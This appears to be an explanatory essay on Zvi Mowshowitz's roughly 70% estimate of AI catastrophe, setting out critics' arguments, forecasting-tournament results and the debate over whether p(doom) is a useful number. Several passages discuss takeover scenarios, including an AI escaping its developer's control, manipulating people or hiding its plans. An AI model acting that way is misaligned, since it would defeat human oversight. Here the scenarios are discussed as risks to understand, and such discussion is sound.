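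International cooperation would help with both halves of the problem. Mowshowitz thinks the easiest first step would be for the US president to promise that antitrust law will not stop AI companies from testing each other's models and making safety agreements. Similar talks with China could follow. He would support slowing the leading companies if AI were about to automate AI research on a large scale, because each model could then build its successor faster than people could react.

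Dalrymple is far more optimistic than Mowshowitz overall, but he thinks the US and China can no longer reach an agreement to slow down AI development. He says alignment is going well enough that each country now fears the other cheating more than it fears its own AI. He thinks an agreement against misuse is still possible. If he is right, progress on alignment has made it harder to get the extra time that Mowshowitz wants for governance.

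Mowshowitz also allows that our luck may continue, or that AGI or superintelligence may take a long time to arrive. Unlike better training or international cooperation, neither depends on anybody making good decisions.

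## What do critics say, and how does Mowshowitz answer?

### The case for a much lower number

Dean Ball puts the danger hundreds of times lower than Mowshowitz does. On Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*, Ball gave his p(doom) as less than 0.1%, while his opponent, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave more than 90%. Ball still signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and explained that the signatories wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace that would still be much faster than the pace at the time. In August 2026 he thought "moderate prudence" would probably be enough, and the letter gives some idea of what he meant.

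One online critic of Ball, trying to be fair to him, thinks his optimism rests on the view that some things may be too difficult for even a superintelligence working very hard. On this view, if overpowering humanity is one of those things, a few sensible precautions could well prevent it. The critic thinks this might be true of biological attacks, but not of an AI that escapes its developer's control, manipulates people or hides its plans.

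Mowshowitz replied on The Cognitive Revolution that the problem needs much more care than it gets. He said the White House was taking advice on AI from economic officials who did not understand it and could not drop everything for six months to learn. He thinks any plan has to work despite this level of ordinary human error. He also thinks caution would require little sacrifice. If someone in 2020 had offered people a much lower risk of catastrophe in exchange for always using models three months behind the best available, he expects they would have accepted at once, since they would get the same future three months later.

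Ball could agree with all of these complaints and keep his claim, because it only covers what happens if people are prudent. But to defend an estimate as low as 0.1%, he also has to show that people will very probably be prudent, or that they would very probably survive even if they weren't.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects to the kind of reasoning that leads to a high estimate. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. Nobody in Gutenberg's day, for example, had any real idea that the printing press would help to produce both modern science and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also suspects that people grow more pessimistic the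 longer they argue about the subject, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated future would hold together. Cowen has funded some alignment research, but he wanted the United States to press ahead with AI because he thought the period of stability was ending anyway and that waiting might let China take the lead.

Mowshowitz answered the post line by line. He thinks broad predictions can be sound even when detailed ones are hopeless. Someone who saw humans master fire could have predicted that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. He considers this the same kind of prediction as his main one about AI, which is that if people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, it will take control of the future by default. He thinks most futures that humans do not steer are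 bad and the good ones are few and hard to reach, so he does not regard doom as one remote scenario among many.

Cowen had anticipated the question of whether anyone should board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and answered that staying on the ground was not an option. Mowshowitz replied that if people must fly eventually, they should work on a safer plane first. Scott Alexander, another blogger, made a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to treat deep uncertainty as evidence of safety. Alexander puts the risk at 33%, so he expects things to turn out all right, but he still thinks Cowen's argument fails.

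Agnosticism alone cannot settle the probability of catastrophe, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing might give 50% each to "humans keep control" and "humans lose control". If this person splits the second into three ways of losing control and weights all four possibilities equally, the probability of losing control rises to 75%. Splitting the first into three instead lowers it to 25%. Mowshowitz made a similar point against Cowen, but the point also weakens his own argument that most possible arrangements of matter and most possible minds would be worthless to us. Developers train a mind on human writing and then on human preferences, rather than picking one at random. His comparison with the rise of humans is stronger because it does not depend on counting possibilities, although humans were not built by the animals they displaced.

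Mowshowitz and Cowen disagree much less about weaker AI. Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance that progress will stall before AI becomes far more capable than people, and he considers Cowen excellent at thinking about what the world would be like in that case.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

Other critics have attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Some of their objections apply to any high estimate. One reviewer lists several points at which people could escape, and estimates the chance that each of them fails, given that the earlier ones have failed too. There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training does not align it, and a 30% chance that researchers cannot fix the problem. The reviewer thinks it is roughly a coin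 flip whether a frightening incident would make people shut AI down (the total implies a 40% chance that they would not), and gives the AI an 80% chance of being able to kill everyone:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The reviewer assigns roughly another 8% to people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Even a 90% chance of failure at each of the five points would give only 59%, lower than Mowshowitz's figure.

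This method is valid only if the later probabilities take full account of the earlier failures. A commenter objected that mistakes in the estimates are likely to be correlated. If researchers have already failed to align AI twice, for example, the problem is probably harder than the forecaster thought, and the people in charge may be less competent, which would make them more likely to ignore a warning.

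Mowshowitz also multiplies probabilities, but in his account people must succeed at every stage. While criticizing Dalrymple's low estimate, he admitted that he was multiplying chances of failure, and said that these were relevant places to look for it. If a good future needed five successes and each had an 80% chance, the chance of getting all five would be about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. The reviewer and Mowshowitz could both be fairly confident about each step and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether humanity must succeed at every step or only one.

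The economist Robin Hanson raised three other doubts about the book, which Mowshowitz answered in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, his 2025 roundup of reactions to it. Hanson thinks joy and happiness may be common among possible minds, so a future that belongs to AI could still have value. Mowshowitz replied that he can easily imagine worlds with happy minds that he would consider worthless. Hanson also doubted the claim that training tells us nothing about what an AI will want later. Mowshowitz said the book doesn't make a claim that strong. Hanson also suggested that people might go on influencing AI for a long time by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest. Mowshowitz expects that influence to shrink rapidly once AI is sufficiently superhuman. Evidence could eventually settle their disagreement about human influence, but not the question of whether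 a world of happy AIs would be a good replacement for ours.

### What the forecasters thought

People who distrust all these arguments may prefer to ask those with a good record of prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, including experts in particular risks and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well on earlier forecasting questions. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the incentives participants had to forecast carefully, explain their forecasts, persuade others and update. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger reports that the experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the superforecasters gave 1%. These totals include extinction caused by AI, so a consistent forecaster's figure for AI could not be higher than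 their figure for all causes.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Mowshowitz's 70%, since he sets no deadline and counts other outcomes besides extinction, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain easily. Months of debate did little to reduce the disagreement among the participants. They disagreed most about AI, and Karger and colleagues could not explain why neither side changed its view.

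Some participants later described the debate as thin. One, who had apparently been classed as a superforecaster without deserving it, commented on Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of the group took part in the discussion, and remembered a teammate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant, on the opposite side, complained that most of those worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning. A third, who had put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated well-known estimates of about 10% as the pessimistic extreme and had not wanted to go higher.

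The wording of a question can also affect estimates a great deal. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages, and wondered whether the format had also produced the experts' high estimates. This effect is a good reason to distrust the difference between a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, but a poor explanation for 70%, which is far from the bottom of the scale.

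Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At least one of the superforecasters' predictions about AI later looked far too cautious. They gave AI a chance of only a few percent of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July 2025.

The superforecasters' error on the Olympiad question doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction. That question was about how fast AI would advance, which is only one part of p(doom). A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 2% chance of leading to doom if it does, has a p(doom) of 1%. If rapid progress made AGI certain to arrive, that figure would rise only to 2%. To reach 70%, the forecaster would have to think AGI much more likely to lead to doom. Faster progress may increase that likelihood by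 leaving less time to prepare, but we can't infer from the Olympiad result how large the increase would be.

The forecasting research also found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-run indicators, even though they disagreed sharply about extinction. If both groups expected roughly the same near future, we cannot use an error about it to judge which group was right about the distant future. The error does weaken the argument for deferring to superforecasters, because their authority comes from their record, and their Olympiad forecast was badly wrong.

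Mowshowitz called it "Obvious Nonsense" to think that if people build superintelligence soon, they will almost certainly survive and stay in control. But a superforecaster could give extinction a 1% chance without believing this, if they expect superintelligence to arrive late or never.

### Why not 98%?

Lists of p(doom) estimates put Yudkowsky above 95%, and his book with Soares is about as pessimistic. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of survival at 0.5% to 2% if anyone builds superintelligence. He recommends the book and agrees with its main claim, except that he would insert "probably" before "everyone dies".

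Much of his reason comes from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI who is more hopeful about alignment. As Mowshowitz understands it, Janus suggests that developers could improve on whatever worked in Claude 3 Opus and produce an AI that tries to do what its makers should have meant. This is much like the self-correcting AI that Mowshowitz hopes for. Yudkowsky objects that developers would still have to get this higher-level aim right, since an AI with the wrong one would not let them fix it. Janus thinks recent models are evidence that the aim is easier to get right than Yudkowsky believes, but admits not fully understanding why. Mowshowitz doubts that people could carry out the plan with anything like current techniques, but he can imagine worlds in which it works, which he cannot say of most technical plans.

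Mowshowitz calls Yudkowsky's confidence extreme, but considers 98% "a lot less absurd than 2%". His own estimate fits this view, since it would take much weaker evidence to move him to 98% than to 2%. A probability of 98% is odds of 49 to 1, about 21 times his odds of 2.33 to 1, while his odds are about 114 times those of someone at 2%.

Some of the gap may come from the conditions on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about superintelligence built with something like today's methods and under something like today's circumstances. If there were a 71% chance of that happening, and no danger otherwise, their 98% would come to about 70% overall. But Mowshowitz also disagrees with them about the conditional claim, because he adds "probably" to it.

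Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, faults Mowshowitz and Alexander for recommending it even though they are much less certain of its main premise. It argues that "details matter" because slightly different stories about how AI takes over call for different research and policies. Mowshowitz thinks the book is right to leave out many of the ways people could lose control, since its case does not depend on them. This is a reasonable defence of the book's warning but a weaker defence of its remedy. Someone who sees a 2% chance of survival has little reason to back anything except a ban on superintelligence. At 30%, alignment research and better training have much more to offer, and a policy that hindered them could do real damage.

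### Is the number worth having?

One LessWrong reader replied to *The Crux List* with questions Mowshowitz had left out, such as whether AI favors attackers or defenders and whether it concentrates power or spreads it. The reader argued that either answer could be good news. If training requires enormous computing power, a lone madman can't build a dangerous AI, and if anybody can train one at home, a few companies won't hold all the power. The reader concluded that p(doom) depends on many facts nobody can know in advance, so people should avoid extremely high or low estimates, be less sure which actions count as precautions, and give more weight to those with practical experience of AI.

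The first conclusion is a problem for Yudkowsky and Ball, but Mowshowitz's 70% estimate is not extreme. The advice about precautions is harder for him to dismiss, since he admits that preventing dictatorship can make runaway competition worse. His own position also has some tension. He wrote *The Crux List* because the answers to its questions could plausibly change people's estimates, yet he told Cowen that one could reject many or most of the detailed assumptions and still expect disaster. Both can be true if the details only move the estimate within a high range, but he has not shown how wide that range is.

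Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom), although some people assumed he had popularized it. In 2008 he advised against making up probabilities by methods that do not involve numbers, and wrote that "numbers should come from numbers." He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That question is more useful for planning, but critics pointed out that it is ambiguous because it does not specify who would carry out the policy, or whether cutting the risk to 10% would count as preventing extinction. Several policies might also be enough together when none would be enough alone.

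Other critics worry about how people use the numbers. They say some people treat an estimate as a sign of which group they belong to, and stop listening to anyone whose figure is too far from their own. A LessWrong essayist who argued the matter with Mowshowitz at LessOnline, a conference for writers, adds that averaging people's estimates can count the same opinion twice. Suppose people are guessing how many beans are in a jar. An expert is about to write 5,000, sees that someone else has written 1,000, and writes 3,000 instead. The expert's guess may now be more accurate, but averaging the two guesses gives the first person's opinion too much weight. Mowshowitz has already lowered his estimate to 70% to allow for other people's optimism, so averaging it with the optimists' own estimates counts their opinions twice.

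The essayist would rather hear how much a piece of evidence has changed someone's mind. A pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of extinction, learn of a promising alignment technique, and end at 9 to 1. Reporting only the 9 to 1 sounds like despair and omits the more useful fact that the technique cut the pessimist's odds by a factor of 11.

The essayist's last complaint is that a forecast can make people forget that they have a choice. Some people give a low p(doom) because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down, but a listener may take the low number to mean that slowing down is unnecessary. A high number can also do harm, because if a government says it expects its rivals to keep racing, they may reasonably conclude that it does not intend to stop either. Giving separate probabilities with and without a slowdown would avoid both misunderstandings. Mowshowitz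 has not done this, though his answer to Ball suggests that his two numbers would differ much only if the slowdown came with extraordinary international cooperation.

At LessOnline, Mowshowitz accepted that p(doom) is vague and unsophisticated, but defended it as catchy enough to make people think about existential risk, which they otherwise tend to ignore. He also asked whether it was bad for prediction markets to give a probability that Donald Trump would win an election. The essayist replied that people could use better questions, and that election odds do not cause the same confusion. Unlike an election market, p(doom) also has no rules for deciding the outcome unless the speaker supplies them.

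Shapira makes a more modest case for the number. He agrees that if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests do not accept that range. Some give figures like 0.1%, and others get stuck on whether such a probability makes sense. He found the debate between Ball and Tegmark much easier to follow once they had given their numbers, because most of their policy disagreement seemed to come from the gap between those numbers, which a vague statement such as "I'm worried about AI" would not have revealed.

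Mowshowitz had made a related point to Cowen in 2023. He wrote that even if competition with China left no safe choice, people should not pretend that a 50% risk is "undefined and therefore almost zero". He wanted to believe the true figure, whether it was 5% or 90%, and he thought that anyone who decided to go ahead should know how dangerous it was.
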